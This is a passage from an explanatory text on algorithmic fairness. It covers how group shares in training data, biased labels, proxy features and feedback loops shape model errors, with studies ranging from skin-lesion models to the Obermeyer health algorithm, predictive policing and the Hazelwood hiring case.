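Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training data from zero to 100 percent in each of five datasets (photographs of skin lesions, records of online students, census incomes, book reviews, and pictures of animals and vehicles), keeping the number of training records constant. As in the table, the average error changed little across a wide middle range, while the errors of the individual groups could change considerably. For the skin photographs, the average rose sharply only when less than a fifth of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. Within that middle range, a developer can often reduce errors for the worse-served group with little increase in the average error.

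The exponent *p* varied widely. It was about 0.5 for the pictures of animals and vehicles, as in the worked example, so doubling a group's records would cut the first term by 29 per cent. It was 0.20 for older patients in the skin data, where doubling would cut the term by 13 per cent, and about 0.02 for women in the income data, where doubling would cut it by about 1 per cent.

Rolf and colleagues warn against taking such estimates literally. In one experiment, they used 5,000 book reviews to calculate how best to divide 40,000 new ones between two genres. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. A small pilot sample can suggest which group needs more data, but it may not be enough to determine how much more.

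Extra records do not always help, although the equation assumes they do. Rolf and colleagues used a set of 16,965 skin images, of which 7,401 came from a single study that contained only harmless lesions. When they left that study out of the training data, the model did better on images from the other studies, and its chance of ranking a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen harmless one rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

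A developer who cannot collect more records can give more weight to the existing records from a small group. Weighting helped most when a group was almost absent from the data, but dividing the records better between groups would have helped more. Weighting had little effect on the student and income data, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. On the images, a method that directly minimises the error of the group with the highest error reduced group errors more than simple weighting did.

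### Reflection and coverage in Californian incomes

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared reflection and coverage by training models to predict people's incomes. They used 2018 census survey data on 195,665 working Californians, with nine features such as age, education, weekly hours, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest. Their reflection sample kept the state's proportions by age, sex and race. For the coverage sample, they gave each person a higher chance of selection the less that person resembled others in the data, so unusual combinations of features appeared more often.

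The study measured disparities between White people, who make up 62.2 per cent of the data, and Native Americans, who make up 0.9 per cent. A proportional sample of this size contains about 280 Native Americans. The first two columns of results are for models that predict the logarithm of income, and the last two are for models that predict whether income exceeds $50,000.

| Training data | Average squared error | Gap in predicted incomes | Accuracy at $50,000 | True positive rate gap |
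|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 training records | 0.7912 | 0.229 | 76.7% | 29.7 points |
| Reflection sample | 0.7915 | 0.240 | 76.7% | 31.6 points |
| Coverage sample | 0.8321 | 0.164 | 75.6% | 25.0 points |

The reflection sample gave a lower average error, while the coverage sample gave smaller disparities between groups. The gap in predicted incomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.240 with the reflection sample to 0.164 with the coverage sample. This gap compares the spread of predictions for the groups without using their actual incomes, so the fall shows that the predictions became more alike, but not that they became more accurate for Native Americans. The gap in true positive rates, which does measure errors, fell only from 31.6 to 25.0 percentage points.

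The model trained on five times as much data did almost exactly as well as the one trained on the reflection sample, so a shortage of records does not explain these results. The problem of the single cutoff is a likelier explanation. The income model was linear, so it assumed, for example, that an extra hour of work a week had the same effect on everyone's predicted log income. Training on the coverage sample changed whose incomes the model fitted best.

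The ranking reversed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the Californian models elsewhere. The coverage sample did better on 41 of the 49 other states and Puerto Rico, and the average improvement in squared error was about 4 per cent. When they repeated the experiment with models trained in Massachusetts, the coverage sample again did worse in that state and similar ones, and better in places that differed more. A reflection sample is therefore safer if the target population will stay like the one that supplied the data, and a coverage sample is safer if the developer expects distribution shift.

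How the developer pursues coverage also matters. A second method, which picked sets of people who differed as much as possible from one another, gave an average error of 0.7989 and a gap in predictions of 0.214, so it raised the error less than the first method but also narrowed the gap less. The first method raises a small group's share only if the group's records look unusual in the features the developer measures, so it doesn't help members of a minority who resemble the majority in those features.

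### Women and men in chest X-ray data

In 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained diagnostic models on chest X-ray datasets with different shares of women and men, and reported that the models did worse on whichever sex was under-represented. Sex imbalance in chest X-ray data has since become a standard example of under-representation.

Later results are more mixed. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, removed women from the training data of a model that detects chest diseases, but kept them in the test data. The true positive rate gap between men and women was 1 percentage point when the training data included all the women, who made up 46 per cent of the dataset, and 6 points when it included none. The gap was 4 points with a fifth of the women removed but 3 points with four fifths removed, so it did not grow steadily. Removing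 every woman also cut the training set nearly in half, and the model found slightly fewer of the true cases among men too, so the smaller dataset probably explains part of the decline. In the same experiments, wrong labels did more damage than leaving women out of the training data.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, cite two other studies of medical images, from 2023 and 2025, in which performance on women stayed the same or fell as their share of the training data rose. In their own experiments, they kept the number of records constant so that only the shares changed. They first trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on eleven versions of the data, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points.

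A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its retraining data contained no older patients or only older patients. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none from that source. Even the models retrained without a group had been trained on it earlier, because the first round of training used a random mix. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, they found the same pattern with larger effects, some ten times as large. A hospital that adapts an existing model may therefore be able to tolerate an imbalance that would harm a model trained from scratch, provided the original training data were varied.

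### When a group's share matters

Alloula and colleagues found that a group's rarity in the original training set and the model's poor performance on it did not reliably predict whether more data would help the group, although developers often assume they do. For example, patients with medical support devices appeared in less than a fifth of the original X-rays, but adding more of these X-rays did not help the model with such patients. An unusual balance of positive and negative labels within a group did not reliably predict an improvement either.

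A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. Before it makes a prediction, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers. If the lists for sick men and sick women are similar, and so are those for healthy men and healthy women, a rule the model learns from men will also work for women. If the lists differ, the model needs examples from both. Alloula and colleagues compared the groups' lists separately for each label, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

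They also proved a limit on the effect. Suppose this distance is at most *ε* for each label, and a developer retrains only the last layer on two datasets that differ in the groups' shares. Then, for each group,

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy

If *ε* is 0.01 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 2.5 points. A large distance between groups allows a large effect but does not guarantee one. In the experiments, groups that were further apart were generally more sensitive to their share of the data. Training a model to keep the groups closer together also made it less sensitive to those shares, although their effect was small to begin with.

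Alloula and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd numbers from even ones. Changing the share of red digits in the training data hardly affected accuracy on red digits, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. Accuracy did depend strongly on the share of low and high digits, because training on 1s and 3s does not help a model recognise a 7.

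In medicine, the differences that most affect a model's accuracy may have little to do with protected attributes. Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images, to a new task. Balancing the new data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing it by imaging procedure, or by whether the X-ray showed the chest from the front or the side, raised the average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 percentage points. In such a case, a developer with a limited budget might improve the model more by collecting more side views than by perfecting the ratio of women to men.

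That conclusion holds only for the groups that someone has compared. Alloula and colleagues split patients into white and non-white, among other divisions, and caution that a model insensitive to this split could still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group. They also warn that others could misuse their findings as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised people. Their distance measure is unreliable for small samples, where it tends to exaggerate the difference between groups, and the smallest group in their skin data had only 60 images. A developer therefore needs a reasonable number of records from a group even to find out whether the model needs more.

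## How does past discrimination pass from accurate records into new decisions?

More records from a group help only if they contain the right information. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men, so she collects more photographs of women and the problem shrinks. The other finds that his model rates women as less suitable for a job than men. He also collects more records of women, but this changes nothing because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new records contain the same kind of ratings as the old ones.

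Suresh and Guttag separate several faults that people often call "biased data". Representation bias means the dataset has too few examples of some people for the model to work well on them. Measurement bias arises when the recorded features or labels differ from what they are meant to measure, often more for one group than another. Label bias is a form of measurement bias. Historical bias remains even if sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world the records describe is itself unfair. If past discrimination made some neighbourhoods poor and poverty led to more crime there, a perfect record of crime would still count against the people who live there now.

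Collecting more data can reduce representation bias because it changes who is in the dataset. It doesn't change how those people are measured or the world the data describes, so measurement bias and historical bias remain.

Calling a pattern historical bias also involves a moral judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a link between a relevant variable and a sensitive characteristic that "in principle" should not exist. Two people who agree on how much men and women earn can still disagree about whether the difference is historical bias, if only one of them thinks the sexes would earn the same in a fair world.

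Whether a record is accurate depends on what people use it to measure. A hospital bill may show exactly what an insurer paid but be a poor measure of how ill the patient was. Much of the discrimination that reaches new decisions does so when developers use a correct record of one thing to measure another.

### Biased decisions as labels

To predict who will do well, developers often have only records of whom somebody chose. At St George's, these records were the panel's gradings. An employer might have managers' hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings.

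Suppose 60 per cent of applicants with certain qualifications are suitable for a job, among women and men alike. The assessors recognise every suitable man but wrongly reject one suitable woman in five. In the records, 60 per cent of these men have a positive label, but only 48 per cent of the women do. If *p* is the true chance that a woman is suitable and *f* is the share of suitable women whom the assessors reject, then

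recorded chance = (1 − *f*) × *p*

A model that selects everyone whose estimated chance is above 50 per cent will accept all the men with these qualifications and none of the women. It therefore rejects every suitable woman with these qualifications, whereas the assessors rejected a fifth of them. It also rejects every other woman whose true chance lies between 50 and 62.5 per cent. Neither more records nor a test on records from the same assessors would reveal the fault.

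Errors do damage mainly when they skew in one direction for one group. Suresh and Guttag point out that purely random errors matter much less, because a large enough dataset averages them out.

### Cost of care in place of need for care

A label can also disadvantage a group even when no one has judged its members. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) exam ​ines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs.

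The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

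The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty in reaching care even with insurance, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

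The bias appeared only in comparisons of Black and White patients with the same score. A simple comparison of the groups would have missed it, because Black patients in the study were sicker and so had higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540 for White patients) and slightly higher scores.

To estimate the effect on admission to the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real model could match that result, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the model has to predict.

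The researchers then tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the top group consists of patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
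|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group then accounted for a smaller share of costs and a larger share of illness. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer the cost label, but a hospital that wants to reach the sickest patients has little reason to use it.

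Doctors could overrule the scores, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled, which was 19.2 per cent. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the patients and input features the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

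The new label, a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care, because doctors can record a condition only if the patient sees them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, adds that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable and well-measured label. Finding the problem required asking whether cost meant the same thing for both groups.

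*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a developer can use a small sample to find which of several labels is least distorted. The sample had 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, and was about 3 per cent of the available data. The method can only compare labels that somebody has collected.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Even if every recorded label is accurate, labels can be missing for people whom an earlier decision excluded, such as rejected borrowers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, note the same gap for rejected job applicants and prisoners who stay in prison.

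An unfair belief can become permanent when a lender gets repayment records only for the loans it makes. Suppose 95 per cent of borrowers in each of two groups would repay, and a lender lends only to groups with an estimated repayment rate of at least 90 per cent. Because of old prejudice, it estimates group B's rate at 85 per cent. It makes no loans to group B, so it receives no records that could correct the estimate. If it overestimates group A's rate at 98 per cent, it keeps lending to that group and soon sees that 5 per cent of borrowers default, so this mistake would not last as long.

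A developer might treat rejected applicants as if they had defaulted, but that would turn the old rejections into labels. The developer could instead train the model only on people who received loans and assume that the rejected applicants resemble them. The lender can't check this assumption without lending to some applicants it would normally reject.

Missing outcomes can lead a model to favour the group that faced discrimination. Suppose interviewers at a medical school held women to a higher standard, for reasons they did not record. The women admitted would tend to do better than the men admitted with the same written qualifications. A model trained on the students' exam results would favour women, while a model trained on the admission decisions would favour men.

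### Proxy features

Deleting a protected attribute from the data rarely removes the information it carried, because several weak clues together can be almost as informative as the attribute itself, even without an obvious clue like the surnames at St George's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that raises overall profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants. The model does this because its data contain the effects of redlining, the American practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods based on who lived there.

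Proxy features are particularly harmful when the labels are biased. In the hiring example, the recorded chance was 60 per cent for men and 48 per cent for women with the same qualifications. If half of the applicants with those qualifications are women and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the men, the model can learn only the average, 54 per cent. It then accepts both groups, although the biased labels still lower the estimate equally for everyone.

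Selection rates may not reveal that a model is using proxies. Ferrara notes that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel. The overall selection rates then look equal, although the model's decisions about individuals depend partly on their group.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can make predictions worse when a model is trained on a stand-in label, such as arrests in place of offences. Developers usually expect an extra feature to help or at worst do nothing. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because the heavy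 policing continues. A model that uses neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and offences worse.

Their rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is linked to the stand-in label in one direction and to the real outcome in the opposite direction. In the arrest example, a developer can calculate the first link but has to assume the second, because nobody has a full record of offences. If heavily policed neighbourhoods also have much more crime than people's arrest records indicate, including the neighbourhood helps.

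Health data allow a more direct test, because they include a measure of illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used an artificial version of Obermeyer's data, built to protect patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Although both models predicted cost, the smaller one found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

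### Removing people and flipping labels

Few datasets contain both the real outcome and a biased version of it, so researchers often introduce the bias themselves. Ceccon and colleagues, whose X-ray experiment showed a small effect of under-representation, did this for eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from seven datasets. In each, they either removed the historically disadvantaged group's members from the training data or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test labels unchanged.

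The table shows the true positive rate gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Proxy strength is the chance that a model trained to predict the protected attribute from the other features ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Data and protected attribute | Unchanged | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
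|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Census income, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Census income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Crime in communities, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Credit risk, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

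Removing the group entirely had a modest effect in most settings. The clearest exception was sex in the income data, where the gap grew from 8 to 21 points. In the chest X-rays, keeping the women but flipping all their positive labels to negative raised the gap to 48 points, far more than removing them did. A model trained only on men can still apply what it has learned to women, but training on the flipped labels makes it predict that women are not ill.

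Flipped labels widened the gap in true positive rates most where the proxy features were strong. In the X-rays, a model could identify the patient's sex almost perfectly. In the reoffending and employment data, it could barely predict race, so the flipped labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups and the gap changed little. When the researchers removed the strongest proxy features from the income data one at a time, flipped labels widened the gap between the sexes less and less.

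Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two changes. In six of the eight settings, with 20 per cent of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of the training data than when it was included. They conclude that it may be better to omit a group than to include it with moderately biased labels. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was clearly larger than its standard deviation only for marital status. There it was 13 points with a standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied, of 6. In the community crime data it was 11 points with a standard deviation of 17.

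Researchers who flip labels artificially know which labels they changed and can measure the harm against the originals. But the originals may be biased too. The reoffending data, for example, come from criminal records, which depend partly on whom the police arrest. Ceccon and colleagues note that their test data are "unbiased" only in the sense that they are a random sample of the original dataset. The experiments therefore measure the damage done by added bias but cannot show how much bias the original data contained.

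The flips were also random among the positive cases in a group. Real mistakes probably cluster, such as among patients with mild symptoms or people who rarely see a doctor, and a model might respond differently to that. Flipping 80 or 100 per cent of a group's positive labels is far more extreme than most real errors. Removing 20 per cent of a group is not the same amount of bias as flipping 20 per cent of its positive labels, so the table does not show which fault is worse in general. The 20 per cent column is the most useful in practice because it shows that moderately biased labels can noticeably widen the gap where proxy features are strong.

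### When predictions produce the next training data

Predictions can influence which records are collected next. Software that tells police where to patrol, for example, also affects where officers find crime. Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this effect in *To predict and serve?*, using an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of such software. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

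Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use, which came from applying a national health survey to a simulated population of the city. The police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, but the estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. When Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

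That result did not depend on feedback, because the algorithm only repeated the pattern in the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted difference between targeted places and the rest of the city then grew. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work, but not how strong it was in any real city.

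PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use predictions from a system in operation. According to the same article, PredPol's founders later found that people of colour in Los Angeles were arrested at about the same rate whether software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests that the software did not make matters worse, but software that exactly copied an unfair pattern would produce the same result.

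Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a simple model. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so that officers find a crime on half of their visits to each, but the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones.

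| Day | Area visited | Crime found | Red and black balls afterwards | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 4 and 2 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 4 and 2 | 67% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 5 and 2 | 71% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 5 and 3 | 63% |

Although the areas are alike, A's average share of visits over many repetitions stays at 60 per cent, where it started, instead of moving towards 50 per cent. Any single run can settle almost anywhere, and in about a quarter of runs A ends up with more than three quarters of the visits. Starting the urn with more balls makes the outcome less random but no fairer. With 300 red and 200 black balls, nearly every run stays within a few percentage points of 60 per cent, so a large body of old records preserves the original imbalance almost exactly.

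Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ even slightly, the share of visits to the area with more crime tends to 100 per cent. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. When B has half the balls in the urn, the next ball added has a 52.4 per cent chance of being for B. When B has 60 per cent of the balls, the chance is 62.3 per cent. The chance is always a little above B's current share.

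The proof does not show how long this takes. With 50 balls of each colour at the start, B's share would typically reach 90 per cent only after more than a trillion recorded crimes, because the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. The loop can run much faster when the areas differ more and the system discards old records. In simulations based on Oakland, one area had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and the other 2.82, and every ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The first area should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but within 1,000 days it was receiving practically all of them.

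Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the data no matter where the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first Oakland area about 60 per cent of the police. That is much closer to the correct share, but this result assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally often.

The researchers also found a way to correct the loop. When an officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. Suppose police spend 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and find a crime on half their days in each. They discover 450 crimes in A and 50 in B. The second draw keeps about a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves 45 from each. New records arrive in proportion to the crime rates, and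 the urn gradually moves towards the true balance.

The correction works like survey weights that compensate for unequal chances of selection. It has the same limit, because no correction can recover crimes in an area that police never visit. Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm by filtering the input records, without changing the program. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated widely and did not settle at the right level, while the corrected ones stayed around it with considerable noise.

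The correction adjusts for where police go, but it also assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice a given crime in either area. If officers search more people in A, they will find more drugs there per visit even if drug crime is equally common in both areas, and the second draw will not correct for this.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Two European equality bodies have examined a deployed system that decides which users see a job advertisement. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes the first decision. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.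 The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness.

*Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that a European human rights institute found that Facebook's algorithm mainly showed "typically female professions" to women and so reinforced stereotypes. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

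France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It recommended that Meta take measures to make its delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

A finding of indirect discrimination concerns a system's effects and does not establish how its training data produced them. Advertising systems commonly learn from responses to earlier advertisements, and when they do, several of the routes could operate together. If women clicked more often on advertisements for nursery staff and men on those for mechanics, a system trained on accurate records of those clicks would keep dividing the jobs in the same way. A click is also only a stand-in for a person's interest in a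 job or ability to do it. A woman who never sees the advertisement for a mechanic cannot click on it, so the next set of records will contain no evidence that she would have applied.

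## Should the data match the whole society or the people the system will be used on?

If a developer matches training data to the people who apply for a job, the data will reflect earlier exclusion, for example of people who never saw the advertisement. Data that match the whole country avoid part of this problem, but the country may differ in important ways from the place where an employer or hospital uses the system.

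### The case for national data and the case for local data

A national dataset is larger than a local one, which matters most for small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about 100 records at a hospital with 10,000 patients, and 10,000 in a national collection of a million. A national reference also lets buyers compare systems from different developers, and it reduces the influence of local peculiarities such as one hospital's scanner or one employer's hiring preferences.

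Chasalow and Levy link the rise of representative sampling to national economic crises that local charity could not relieve. Governments needed to know the condition of individuals across the country to distribute aid, and large businesses and election campaigns also wanted national figures. A hospital that wants to predict which of its own patients will fall ill needs to know about those patients rather than the country as a whole.

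Local data come from the people, equipment and procedures the system will have to work with. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2019 proposal by Kelly and colleagues that each healthcare provider assemble its own test set to compare the available algorithms on a representative sample of its population. They also quote Torralba and Efros, who found that adding training images whose biases differed from those of the test images made a classifier less effective.

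Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, argue for sharing medical data nationwide so that it reflects the diversity of the United States, because diet, weather and exposure to dangerous chemicals vary from place to place. In a journal letter on the same research, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*, they wrote that training data should "mirror the populations for which algorithms ultimately will be used". These two aims are easy to confuse because they coincide for a product that hospitals use across the country, but they differ for one that a single hospital uses.

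*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used US census data to compare a model trained on the whole country with models trained on each state, for tasks such as predicting income or employment. The results differed significantly. When a model trained in one state was tested in another, its accuracy and its fairness could each get better or worse, with no reliable pattern. Larger datasets did not necessarily reduce the disparities between groups. A developer therefore cannot assume that national data are safer because the dataset is larger, or that data from a neighbouring state will be an adequate substitute for local data.

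### Residents, patients and applicants

A developer who decides to match the local population still has to decide who belongs to it. Suppose 30 per cent of the residents of a hospital's district belong to group B and the rest to group A, and illness is equally common in both. In group A, 80 per cent of people who fall ill go to the hospital, but in group B only 40 per cent do, perhaps because the hospital has treated them badly before. Group B makes up 30 per cent of ill residents but less than 18 per cent of patients.

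If the hospital uses a model to read its patients' scans, the patients are the target population, and a dataset with 18 per cent from group B reflects them. If it uses the model to decide which residents to invite for screening, the residents are the target population, and the same dataset has only about three fifths as many records from group B as it should. If the hospital improved its treatment of group B, more of them would come, and data that matched its past patients would no longer match its current ones.

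### One set of hires and two labour markets

Employers face a similar choice between comparing their hires with residents, qualified workers or applicants. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the federal government accused a school district near St Louis, Missouri, of discriminating against Black teachers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act had applied to public employers only since March 1972. Over the next two school years the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15, or 3.7 per cent, were Black.

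The trial court compared the district's teachers with its pupils, few of whom were Black, and found no discrimination. The appeals court compared them with all teachers in St Louis County and the city of St Louis, of whom 15.4 per cent were Black, and found discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison with pupils and held that the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the labour market from which the district hired. The general population can serve as the reference for truck drivers, because many people can drive a truck or soon learn to, but not for jobs that require special qualifications.

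That left the question of which areas the labour market covered. The district argued that the city should be excluded because it tried to keep its teaching staff half Black and so attracted Black teachers who might have applied elsewhere. Without the city, 5.7 per cent of the county's teachers were Black.

The court measured the gap by asking how much the number of Black hires would vary by chance. If a district hires *n* teachers at random from a labour market with a Black share of *p*, the expected number of Black hires is *n* × *p*. The standard deviation of the number of Black hires is

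√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

With a share of 15.4 per cent, the expected number is 405 × 0.154 ≈ 62.4 and the standard deviation is √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846) ≈ 7.3. The actual number, 15, is 47.4 lower, or 6.5 standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for the county alone and for the pupils, though the court did not do the one for the pupils.

| Reference population | Black share | Expected among 405 hires | Standard deviation | Position of the 15 actual hires |
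|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils, 1972–73 | 2.3% | 9.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 standard deviations above |
| Teachers in the county, without the city | 5.7% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 standard deviations below |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 standard deviations below |

The court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to suspect that race had played a part. By that rule, the same 15 hires are strong evidence against the district when compared with one labour market and weak evidence when compared with the other. If the pupils are the comparison group, the district appears to have hired more Black teachers than expected. Counting only part of the city could still change the result, because the gap exceeds three standard deviations whenever the Black share of the labour market is above about 8 per cent.

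The period matters as well as the place. In 1973–74, 22 of the district's 1,231 teachers were Black, more than five standard deviations below the number expected even at 5.7 per cent. But most of the 1,231 had been hired before the law applied to the district.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court without choosing between the two figures. It left the trial court to consider questions including how far the city's policy had changed the make-up of its staff and how many of the city's Black teachers would have preferred to work elsewhere. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the city plainly belonged in the labour market because about a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired lived there. He estimated that fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers. He thought that even hiring 15 when 23 would be expected pointed towards discrimination, although he hesitated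 to treat it as proof.

Applicants are the people the district could actually have hired, which may make them a better reference than either labour market, but the district had influenced who applied. The court said that reliable figures on applicants would be very relevant. Justice White, in an opinion printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), had reservations about how little weight such figures had received. In the 1960s the district sent recruiters to mostly white colleges and made no serious effort to recruit at Missouri's two mostly Black four-year colleges. It never visited one of them, which was in nearby St Louis. If few Black teachers applied, the district's recruiting may have been part of the reason.

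A developer who trained a hiring model on these 405 records would face the same problem. The records under-represent Black teachers by a factor of about four compared with the larger labour market and about one and a half compared with the smaller one. Adding records from the whole region would bring in more Black teachers, but those records would also reflect the city's hiring policy.

### Where medical training data come from

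Kaushal and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, published from 2015 to 2019, that used American patients' data to train algorithms for diagnosis from images. They could identify the home state of at least one group of patients in 56 of the studies. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while 34 states did not appear.

According to Stanford HAI, which published their policy brief, 71 per cent of the 56 studies used patients from at least one of those three states, which have about a fifth of the US population. About 60 per cent used patients only from those states. The other 18 studies used only groups of patients drawn from several states, so the 71 per cent figure does not cover them. The review recorded where the data came from but did not test whether the algorithms worked worse in the states missing from the data.

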